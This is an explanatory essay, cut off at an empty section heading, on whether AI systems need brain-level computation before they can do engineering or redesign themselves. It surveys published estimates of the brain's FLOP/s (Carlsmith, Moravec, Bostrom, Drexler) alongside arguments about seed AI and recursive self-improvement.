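# Must computers match the human brain before AI engineers can redesign themselves?

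## What does it mean to say that brain parity is a precondition?

Forecasters of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often use the human brain as a yardstick for hardware. They estimate how much computation a brain does, usually in FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second on numbers with a decimal point), and then predict when computers will do as much. That point is brain-compute parity. Many writers have treated parity as a precondition. They assume that until computers reach it, no machine will do the work of a human mind, including that of the engineers who design machines.

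The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that until hardware is as powerful as a human brain, it is "probably foolish" to think that people will be able to create human-equivalent intelligence. He allowed one exception, which he called farfetched, that weaker hardware might run a human equivalent if its builders settled for a being that was literally slow. He thought it much more likely that devising the software would take many false starts and a lot of experimentation, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

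Vinge tied parity to engineering in particular. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, participants disagreed by many factors of ten about how far the computers of the day fell short of a brain. Vinge wrote that if the most pessimistic of them were right, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work that further progress needed. He credited computer-aided design with removing low-level drudgery, so his inference only works if automating the more demanding design work requires something like a brain's worth of hardware.

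Meeting a precondition, such as having enough hardware, does not guarantee the result, and Vinge recognized this. In an email discussion between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he ranked possible futures by likelihood. He ranked second a future in which superhuman intelligence never arrives because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.

### Good's argument and the seed AI

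The argument for why design matters so much goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In a passage that Vinge quotes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

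Good himself thought that designing the first such machine would require a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both, and he expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. In a passage that the website organism.earth reproduces, he said the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", doing a very large number of things at once, even if computer pulses came a million times faster than the brain's.

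His definition is broader than his argument requires. It describes a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity, but the explosion depends only on skill at designing machines. A machine that was bad at history or diplomacy would start the same explosion if it designed machines well enough.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) replaced "intelligence" with any self-amplifying capacity, meaning a capacity whose growth brings at least a proportionate growth in the ability to build systems that have it. One of his candidates was programming ability. He added that the path to superintelligence "need not start at the human level", since a much weaker system that could improve itself might eventually reach superintelligence. But the clearest example of a system able to amplify intelligence is the human one, and it wasn't obvious to him that anything less intelligent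 could do it. He also conceded that intelligence may correlate poorly with design capacity. He raised this as a way the intelligence explosion could fail, since smarter systems might be no better at design. But a poor correlation would also allow a good designer that is not very intelligent overall.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about self-improving AI from the 1990s, took credit for the term "seed AI" in his mailing-list message *Re: AI* (1999). A seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or can build new infrastructure through nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky specified that the seed would be "initially dumber than human".

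This does not quite deny Vinge's claim, because a system can start below human ability while running on more hardware than a brain has, if its software is inefficient enough. Yudkowsky's plan included ensuring that adequate hardware existed and running the final program on rented supercomputers. The parity claim concerns the link between how capable a system is and how much computation it uses.

### What counts as an AI engineer

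An artificial design engineer is an AI system that turns a stated need into a working design, in software, hardware or another technical field. The term covers very different machines, so it helps to distinguish three grades.

A design tool handles one kind of design, such as laying out circuits or searching for efficient wing shapes, and a person has to state the problem in a form the tool accepts.

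A general engineering agent accepts a need in ordinary language, works across fields, and plans, tests and revises as it goes. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, define an agent as a system, built on a large language model, that observes its situation, acts and repeats until some stopping condition. By their definition a model that answers once is no agent, while the same model in a loop with tools and memory is. (The automated design systems that the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler proposed would fall somewhere between a tool and an agent of this kind.)

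An AI researcher designs AI. It proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and looks for better algorithms. Chen and colleagues distinguish carrying out research from setting its direction, which means choosing the problems that deserve attention. An AI researcher in the full sense does both.

The AI company Anthropic has described its own work as moving up through roughly these grades. The timeline in its *When AI builds itself* begins with people writing all the code, followed by chatbots that supplied short snippets, coding agents that wrote entire files, and agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last entry, dated only "20XX?", agents build and train the models themselves. Anthropic's Jack Clark considers that the likely next step, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

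The parity claim is weak when applied to design tools, some of which Vinge listed as already in use in 1993. The dispute is about AI systems that act as general agents or researchers.

### How deep the redesign goes

In self-reengineering, an AI system redesigns the things that determine its own ability. It has five grades, which differ in what it takes to tell whether a change helped.

| What the system changes | Example | What it takes to try the change |
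|---|---|---|
| Its tools and prompts | Writing a helper program, or rewording its own standing instructions | Running the same model again |
| Its code | Rewriting the software that manages its memory and tools | Running the same model again, with tests |
| Its training | Producing new data or scores for a model to learn from | A training run |
| Its architecture | Changing how the parts of its network connect | Usually a training run from scratch |
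| Its chips | Designing a faster processor | Simulation, then manufacture |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the software end of this range in a similar order, based on how long a change lasts. Choosing a different stored skill affects one session, an edited prompt persists, and an update to the model's weights (its adjustable internal numbers) is permanent. The guide's example of a shallow case is Voyager, an agent that learned to play the video game Minecraft by writing small programs and storing the ones that worked. Its library of programs grew, but the underlying model did not change.

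Chips come last in the table, but they were prominent in the early arguments. Chalmers credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with the case for a "speed explosion". Suppose human-level AI designers need two years of work to double processor speed, and then move onto the new processors. They now do two years of work in one calendar year, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years. Chalmers points out that physical limits would eventually stop the doublings. The sum also leaves out the time a factory needs to make the chips.

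*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system that takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications, and then uses the revised version to improve further, so a single improvement isn't enough. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy set out definitions in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises his three levels. Plain self-modification changes the code without necessarily improving anything, as some computer viruses do. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. Strong self-improvement makes the system better at improving itself.

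Yampolskiy's levels are independent of the five grades. For example, an AI would make a weak improvement to something deep if it designed itself a faster chip but became no better at designing. It would make a strong improvement to something shallow by rewriting its own prompt in a way that helped it write better prompts.

It also matters who checks the result. Chen and colleagues distinguish systems in which a person reviews each change, systems in which people only audit an automatic signal, and closed loops with no human review. This distinction matters for parity because if a person picks the problem and throws out the bad designs, a human brain has done some of the computation behind the finished design. The machine's computation alone then understates how much the job required.

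### Three kinds of compute

The claim that a computer matches the brain is ambiguous because it could refer to three kinds of compute. Run-time compute is what a finished AI system uses while it works. Training compute is the total used to produce that system by learning from data. Experiment compute is what researchers, human or artificial, use to test ideas for better AI.

Forecasters convert between these quantities in explicit steps, as Ajeya Cotra did in her 2020 forecast. According to a summary posted with *Draft report on AI timelines*, the forecast's key hypothesis is that a transformative AI model would use about as much compute as a human brain. Her method first converts the brain's computation into the run-time compute of a neural network, then converts that into the compute needed to train the network. Someone could accept the first conversion but reject the second.

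A hypothetical case shows how far the three can diverge. Let B be whatever rate, in FLOP/s, turns out to match a brain, and suppose a finished AI engineer runs at B/100. While it works, it is far below parity.

Training compute is most naturally compared with the total computation a brain does while its owner grows up and learns a profession. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so that total is roughly 10⁹ × B FLOP. If the developers used 10¹¹ × B FLOP for training, they used a hundred times the human figure. If they had first trained fifty trial versions, each with a tenth of that compute, their experiments used 5 × 10¹¹ × B FLOP, five times as much as the final training run. So although this engineer runs at a hundredth of a brain's computing rate, producing it this way required going far past parity in both training and experiments. A program written entirely by hand could reverse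 the pattern, using no training compute but running at a rate above B.

If Vinge's slow mind is a human-equivalent program running on hardware at B/100, it takes a hundred times as long over each thought. Its rate is below parity, but each thought still takes the same number of operations, so this exception saves no computation. People who say that an AI engineer could need much less than a brain usually make the stronger claim that it could finish each design with fewer operations. Vinge's prediction about false starts is mostly about experiment compute.

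Whether parity has been reached also depends on what counts as one system. A thousand copies of the engineer above, running side by side, together use 10B, so the data centre is above parity even though each copy is below it.

### Copying a brain, matching it, or doing one of its jobs

Whole brain emulation means software that copies a particular brain's structure in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Chalmers uses "emulation" similarly, for a simulation of internal processes close enough to replicate approximate patterns of behaviour. A functional match is a looser target, requiring only that a system perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, by any method.

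The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's widely used study, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), concerns the functional match. Carlsmith looked for an amount of computational power *sufficient* to match the brain's capabilities. That amount may be far more than is necessary, so it cannot be treated as a minimum without further argument.

An AI engineer has a narrower job again. It has to match people at design and can be hopeless at everything else. Write C for the least computation that any possible program would need to reach each target at human speed. Then

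C(engineering) ≤ C(functional match) ≤ C(emulation).

The inequality follows from the definitions, because a faithful emulation of a capable person would also be a functional match, and a functional match would be able to do the engineering. The definitions don't determine how large the gaps are. C(engineering) could be far below C(functional match) if design uses a small part of the mind, or close to it if open-ended engineering uses nearly everything a mind does.

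### Three senses of "necessary"

People who call parity necessary may also disagree about what "necessary" means. The strongest claim is that logic or physics requires parity, so no possible program could do the engineering with less computing power. A weaker claim is that any method people are likely to find will require parity, even though leaner programs are possible. The weakest is that the first AI engineers will happen to run on hardware past parity because that hardware is available.

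Carlsmith's appendix on what "brain FLOP/s" could mean has headings along similar lines. One concept places no constraints on the program, another requires the program to resemble the brain, and a third requires it to be findable.

If logic or physics made brain parity necessary, every method people could find would need it, including those used to build the first AI engineers. But if the first AI engineers use more computation than a brain, that doesn't show that parity is necessary, because it may only reflect what their builders could afford.

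In his own paragraph, Vinge accepted that brain parity is a precondition in one sense and denied it in another. He granted that a slow human equivalent might run on weaker hardware, and so denied that logic or physics demands brain-level speed. But he expected the first such machines to appear on hardware well beyond the brain, because he thought the search for the software would be long and clumsy. A proof that some small, fast program could do everything a human engineer does would not change that expectation. To change it, a critic would have to show that someone was likely to find the program before the big computers arrived.

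## How much computation does a human brain do?

Estimates of "brain FLOP/s" describe how fast a computer would have to run to do the brain's work. Nobody can measure this number directly in a brain, because a FLOP is an operation that a digital computer performs on numbers, while neurons (nerve cells) exchange electrical pulses and chemicals.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, used a bridge analogy to explain the difference between how much computation is enough to match the brain and how much is necessary. Suppose a builder wants to build a brick bridge across a river, and the only existing bridge is steel. The builder might calculate how many bricks could replace that much steel and conclude that 100,000 are enough. A better design might need far fewer, but the builder can't learn how many by studying the steel bridge.

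Carlsmith did the work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI might match people at various tasks. He isn't a neuroscientist, so he consulted more than thirty experts. He tried four methods of estimating the brain's computation.

### Counting spikes

Carlsmith put the most weight on the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses called spikes. Each spike travels along a fibre to junctions called synapses, where it usually triggers the release of chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. He reasoned that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

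For the signals at synapses, the estimate is a multiplication:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second

10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The synapse count comes from roughly 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The firing rate is more disputed. Many older estimates assumed 10 or even 100 spikes per second, but Carlsmith thought energy use ruled out the higher figure. He relied on a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, who estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) and found that a rate of 1.8 would consume more energy than the whole brain normally does. Recordings from patients show higher rates. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives typical baseline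 rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second, but electrodes may disproportionately detect the more active cells, so the average remains uncertain. An average of 10 would raise the top of the range to 10¹⁸.

The lower figure of one FLOP per spike comes from counting each spike as a single addition of the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The upper figure of 100 allows for more complicated processes. One of the more demanding models that Carlsmith considered, by Rahul Sarpeshkar, uses 40 FLOP to calculate how a synapse's effect changes over 20 milliseconds.

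Determining whether each neuron fires also takes computation. Carlsmith allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which again comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s over 10¹¹ neurons. The high end is roughly enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane. Adding this range to the previous one at most doubles the total, which matters little in an estimate this rough.

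Carlsmith guessed that learning fits within the same range, partly because many of its processes are slow, but he called learning a significant source of uncertainty. He expected the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse widely and signals from non-neuronal cells, to add little computation because they are slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant than spikes.

The true figure could be above or below this range. One group trained a neural network to reproduce a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and scaling up that network to the whole brain suggests about 10²¹ FLOP/s. But the group showed only that a network of that size works, and a smaller one might too. The figure could also be lower because neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. Carlsmith found the arguments for a lower figure more convincing.

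His experts disagreed largely because they put the burden of proof in different places. Some started from simple models that had worked and asked for evidence that more detail was necessary, while others started from the brain's full biological complexity and wanted evidence that any of it could safely be left out. Neuroscience can't yet settle this. When Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulated microprocessor whose workings they could observe completely, the techniques revealed interesting patterns but failed to explain how the chip processed information.

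### Scaling up from the retina

The second approach, the functional method, starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. The best-known version is by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who used the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, took its job to be detecting edges and motion. About a million fibres leave the retina, each reporting on one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so

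10⁶ detections × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁴ instructions per second. (An instruction isn't exactly a FLOP, but the difference hardly matters at this precision.) That is 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec conceded was probably too few to simulate an actual neuron. His figure assumes very efficient programs that imitate what a thousand neurons do together.

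Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing speed against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special-purpose chips equivalent to a general-purpose computer running at about a thirtieth of that speed. The estimate fits the match if Kasparov's brain was about one-thirtieth efficient at chess, which Moravec found plausible. However, nobody had measured that efficiency, so the comparison is only weak support for his estimate.

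A bigger problem is that the retina does more than find edges. It can anticipate motion, adapt to different lighting and signal that something expected is missing. Carlsmith very roughly estimated that newer neural networks, which predict the retina's output more fully, would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for one retina. The scaling factor is also uncertain, since the brain is between 10³ and 10⁶ times the retina depending on whether the comparison uses mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Those factors give 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain with Moravec's retina figure and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ with the neural networks, so the method doesn't constrain the answer much.

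Carlsmith also made an estimate by comparing the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, with a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. The network uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten images a second that people can recognise. His middle guesses, which he described as "very made-up", were that comparable work occupies 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and that fully human performance would take a hundred times the network's computation. These guesses imply 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

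The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined the two approaches in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and got about 10¹⁷ operations per second. He considered this close to an upper bound, took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower one, and attributed the gap to redundancy among neurons. A lower firing rate can also explain most of the gap, without redundancy. Replacing his 100 signals per second with 0.1 to 1 spikes per second gives between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

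### Physical limits and communication

The third method, the limit method, gives an upper bound. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, is that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. A conventional computer erases bits whenever it performs a FLOP, so Carlsmith took 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s as the most that an ideal computer could perform on the brain's power. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg did a similar calculation in *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016) and got 1.6 × 10²² operations per second, but he used less than half the energy per operation that the formula gives.

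This isn't a strict ceiling on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, because the brain may not do anything resembling a FLOP, and in theory a machine can compute while erasing very little information. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were nonetheless confident that the true requirement is far lower. One reason to think the brain operates far below the limit is a simple neuron model, cited by Sandberg, that loses about one bit per spike. At one spike per neuron per second, the whole brain would lose only about 10¹¹ bits per second.

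The communication method, the last of the four, compares how fast brains and computers move information. Processors sit idle when they can't get data, so a well-designed system should have computation roughly in proportion to its communication. AI Impacts, a research group, treated each spike through a synapse as one step along a network and estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ steps per second. Supercomputers do about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every such step per second, which implies 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. The researcher Paul Christiano's loose comparison of the brain's communication with that of a single V100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) sold for about $10,000 in 2020, suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith had not vetted either estimate. Both also depend on the assumption that evolution and chip designers strike a similar balance between moving data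 and processing it.

### What Carlsmith concluded

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that a computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. He saw less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s would be needed. These are personal judgements. He found no consensus among experts, and he warned that the group he ended up talking to may have over-represented people sympathetic to low estimates.

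He cautioned that, as with the bridge, a sufficient budget may be far above the minimum. Having the hardware also doesn't mean that anyone can write or train the software, which he said might be extremely difficult. Fugaku, the fastest supercomputer of 2020, already ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than both his best guess and the top of his mechanistic range, but he did not infer that brain-level AI was close.

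Christiano gave Carlsmith one reason to think that the brain might use close to the minimum computation needed for what it does. He expected that, of all the tasks people can do, the brain performs at least some about as efficiently as possible while using most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this. If Christiano is right, a machine that matches people at everything can't use much less computation than the brain. A machine that only does engineering might still use much less, unless engineering is one of those tasks.

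### Why emulation costs more

Whole brain emulation has a stricter target and a far larger possible bill. In a 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated its requirements at different levels of biological detail. Carlsmith reports these figures from it:

| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons, in an analog network model | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
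| The cell's metabolic chemistry | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The consensus in an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation was that the detail required lies somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolic chemistry. Even within that range, estimates of the computation needed span seven orders of magnitude. Zanichelli and colleagues quote a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ from the same roadmap, excluding the molecular extreme, and say that hardware requirements remain "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation needs.

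Emulation needs more than a functional match. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. To do that, it has to reproduce the person's actual wiring, cell types and changing synapses. Someone building an AI engineer doesn't have to copy any of these and can use any program that designs well.

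Estimates of a brain's computation depend heavily on the level of detail. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) estimates that emulating a fruit fly's brain would take 10⁹ FLOP/s if one counts only the traffic between neurons, and 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if one includes the computation within each neuron. The second figure is slightly more than Carlsmith's best guess for a human, but it is the computation needed to copy a fly's brain closely, whereas Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to do the same tasks as a human brain.

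Researchers have built simulations with as many neurons as a human brain. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes one with 86 billion simple model neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, less than half the lowest usual estimate of the number of synapses in a real brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it used about 14,000 GPUs and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They class such projects as feasibility studies because no one has a map of the human brain's connections to put into them. Biologists had mapped the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, by 1986, but Carlsmith found in 2020 that nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

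### A lifetime of computation

Carlsmith's best guess also puts a number on the thirty-year human total that serves as the yardstick for training compute:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

This lifetime total is a biological anchor, a quantity from biology that forecasters use to estimate what AI will need. All the uncertainty in the first factor carries over, so the mechanistic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s becomes 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP over a lifetime.

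The 10²⁴ FLOP figure is only loosely comparable to the computation needed to train a machine. It counts every second, including sleep, but leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain's starting structure before any individual began to learn. The comparison also assumes that a machine would learn as much from each operation as a child does, which estimates of brain FLOP/s neither support nor refute. Training an equally capable system would take more than 10²⁴ FLOP with a worse learning method and less with a better one.

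### Memory, bandwidth and sparse activity

FLOP/s measures only arithmetic. A computer also has to store the numbers it works on and move them to the processor in time. Carlsmith assumed adequate memory and bandwidth, though he acknowledged that they are often the bottleneck in brain modelling. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

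Earlier writers did not expect memory to be the limiting factor. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 10¹⁴ bytes. This matched his estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second, since computers had long had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. Bostrom argued that processing speed would be a limit before memory was, but his argument depended on each synapse handling 100 signals a second. At one spike per second and one FLOP per spike, a synapse needs as many bytes of storage as FLOP/s.

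Hardware has since developed in ways that don't suit brain simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. They estimate that simulating a mouse brain would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which one modern GPU can deliver, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which is more than one GPU has. The *Digital Twin Brain* paper also identifies memory and communication, rather than computation, as the bottleneck at human scale. A machine can therefore exceed the brain's FLOP/s figure and still be unable to run anything brain-like at full speed. This is a serious objection to declaring parity based on a chip's advertised speed, though it matters less for an AI engineer that doesn't need to store as many connections as a brain has.

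The count also depends on how software handles inactive synapses. Most synapses are silent at any given moment, and Sandberg says the brain lacks the energy to fire more than 1% of its neurons at once. Carlsmith counts no computation for a silent synapse, but many simulators update every synapse at every time step. With millisecond steps, that means 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, which must then be multiplied by the FLOP per update. Zanichelli and colleagues found that computing only when a spike arrives can cut the requirement by a couple of orders of magnitude or more, but few GPU tools support this, and the savings shrink in dense networks that fire often.

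### The energy argument

The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued from energy use that thinking machines are a long way off. In a 2015 essay that Sandberg quotes, he claimed that a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, at least about half of all the power humanity uses. He estimated that the brain uses about 10 watts, a trillion times less. Closing that gap would take about 40 doublings in efficiency, or 120 years at three years per doubling.

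Sandberg calculated that, at the average energy use per operation at the time, Krauss's 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than nearly all published estimates of the brain's computation. He also pointed out that efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years, not every three. The power requirement depends mostly on which brain estimate is used. A good GPU of 2016 used about 0.04 billionths of a joule per FLOP, so at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s the chips would draw about 40 kilowatts. That is 2,000 times what a brain uses, but 250 million times less than Krauss's figure. A computer connected to the grid doesn't have to match a brain's efficiency to match its abilities.

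Sandberg's more important reply was that a person and a machine need not spend the same energy on the same task. Adding up a thousand numbers takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds, because the person has to represent each number in a slow and redundant way, while the computer works on it directly. If reasoning in general can run on compact representations like this, we can infer little about AI's energy use from the energy used by billions of firing neurons. Sandberg acknowledged that the same mental tasks might be done by "far less or far more efficient systems" than the brain. The energy argument therefore doesn't rule out AI, but AI could still need a lot of energy.

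### Living with a factor of ten thousand

The estimates have not converged since. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper that measures civilisation's computing in units of brains, uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for one brain. It reports estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ in the literature and says that the question has no canonical answer. Carlsmith's mechanistic range extends lower, to 10¹³.

Suppose an AI engineer runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is a hundred times the brain's computation if a brain does 10¹³ FLOP/s, but only one percent of it if a brain does 10¹⁷. Citing respectable estimates, one writer could present this system as proof that machines can do engineering with far less computation than a brain, while another could say it worked only because its hardware far exceeded the brain's. The choice of estimate can also move the forecast date for matching the brain by about twenty years, which is how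 long a ten-thousandfold increase takes if computation doubles every eighteen months.

Only results outside the range avoid this problem. An AI engineer that worked well at 10¹² FLOP/s would be below parity on nearly every estimate here, which would be strong evidence that parity isn't necessary. One that ran at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would be above the whole mechanistic range, but a program using less computation might have been able to do the same job. A machine that fails at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s doesn't settle much either, because it may have enough hardware but the wrong software.

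## Why might a design engineer need much less than a brain?

Four premises support the argument that an AI engineer could work with far less computation than a brain. Designing things is only part of what a brain does. Machines have matched some human abilities, such as transcribing clear speech, with very little computation. Evolution shaped the brain's methods to run on cells, so methods that suit computer chips better probably exist. The knowledge an expert uses may fit in a small amount of memory. Each premise could be true independently, and some would save much more computation than others.

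### Design is only one of the brain's jobs

Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986), reissued as *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), that a machine could be a powerful designer while showing few other human traits. He divided AI into technical AI, which deals with the physical world, and social AI, which deals with human minds. Technical AI alone would be enough for such a designer, and he expected it to lead to automated engineering and scientific research. A machine would need social AI to pass Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to convince a judge, by typed conversation, that it is a person.

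Drexler defined automated engineering as engineering design done by computers, which would eventually turn broad specifications into detailed designs with little or no human help. He expected it to grow out of computer-aided design as programs took over more of the choices that engineers still made themselves. He pointed to EURISKO, an early program that had already produced some designs of its own.

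The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", also thought that intelligence didn't have to be humanlike. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he called Turing's test one-sided because a machine that passes it is certainly intelligent, but a machine could be intelligent without knowing enough about people to imitate one.

McCarthy's example of MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and suggested treatments, shows both the strength and the limits of this premise. MYCIN did better than medical students or practising doctors, though it had concepts only for things like bacteria, symptoms and treatments, and none for patients, hospitals or death. McCarthy added that the usefulness of such programs depended on their users' common sense. Similarly, an engineering program with no concept of a pedestrian could calculate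 the stresses in a footbridge, but somebody would have to add the load from people leaning on the railings.

Once trained, an AI engineer might also not need the brain's machinery for learning. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler distinguished learning from competence. We call a child intelligent because they can learn, and a senior expert intelligent because they can solve hard problems. In principle, an expert who could no longer learn could still solve those problems. That seems right for familiar problems but less convincing for designing a new kind of machine, since engineers usually learn a lot during such a project.

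Leaving out the parts of the brain that design doesn't use wouldn't, by itself, reduce the computing needed very much. If design uses a tenth of the brain, the reduction is a factor of ten, which is small compared with the ten-thousandfold spread in estimates of the whole brain's computing. For a reduction of a factor of a hundred, design would have to use no more than 1% of the brain.

The saving also depends on whether one counts neurons or parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). An engineer without a body might not need the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head best known for coordinating movement, which contains about 70 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Nearly all of those neurons have only about five synapses each, according to the machine learning researcher Beren Millidge. He estimates that the cerebellum is equivalent to a neural network with 0.5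 to 1 trillion parameters, and the whole brain to one with 10 to 30 trillion. Leaving out the cerebellum would therefore remove about four-fifths of the neurons but at most a tenth of the parameters.

### Machines have matched some abilities cheaply

Drexler returned to the subject in a much longer *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its fortieth chapter he considered whether a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, already had more capacity than a human brain. He did not count neurons or synapses. He took narrow tasks that machines did about as well as people, and compared two fractions for each:

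machine fraction = computation the task takes ÷ 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

brain fraction = brain activity the task would take ÷ all the brain's activity at that moment

ratio = brain fraction ÷ machine fraction

If a task uses a larger fraction of the brain than of the machine, the machine has more capacity, and the ratio of the two fractions shows how many times more it has.

Drexler's most striking case was Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu. It transcribed English and Mandarin about as accurately as people did, and needed roughly 10⁹ FLOP/s to keep up with one speaker, which is a millionth of the machine's capacity. Drexler estimated that the brain areas relevant to hearing and understanding speech probably make up more than 1% of the brain. He then assumed that the equivalent of the recogniser's job would take a tenth of that, or about a thousandth of the brain. If a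 thousandth of the brain does the same work as a millionth of the machine, the machine has a thousand times the brain's capacity.

| Task | Machine's computation (FLOP/s) | Assumed fraction of the brain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech as it arrives | 10⁹ | 1/1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sorting ten photographs a second into 1,000 classes | 10¹⁰ | 1/1,000 | 100 |
| Translating one sentence a second | 10¹¹ | 1/100 | 100 |
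| Finding edges and motion, as the retina does | 10⁹ | 1/100,000 | 10 |

The last row reworks Moravec's old calculation. Drexler thought it understated the ratio, because an active retina is presumably busier than the same volume of ordinary brain tissue. He suggested that correcting for this would raise the ratio above 100.

He drew a more cautious conclusion than most of these rows suggest, judging the ratio to be about 10 or more. This puts the brain at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. He argued that anyone who disagreed would have to believe that a range of substantial mental tasks each took an implausibly small fraction of the brain, which for speech would be under a millionth.

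If Drexler is right that cheap hardware could match the entire brain, an AI engineer could run on such hardware even if engineering uses the entire brain.

### What if the assumed fraction is wrong?

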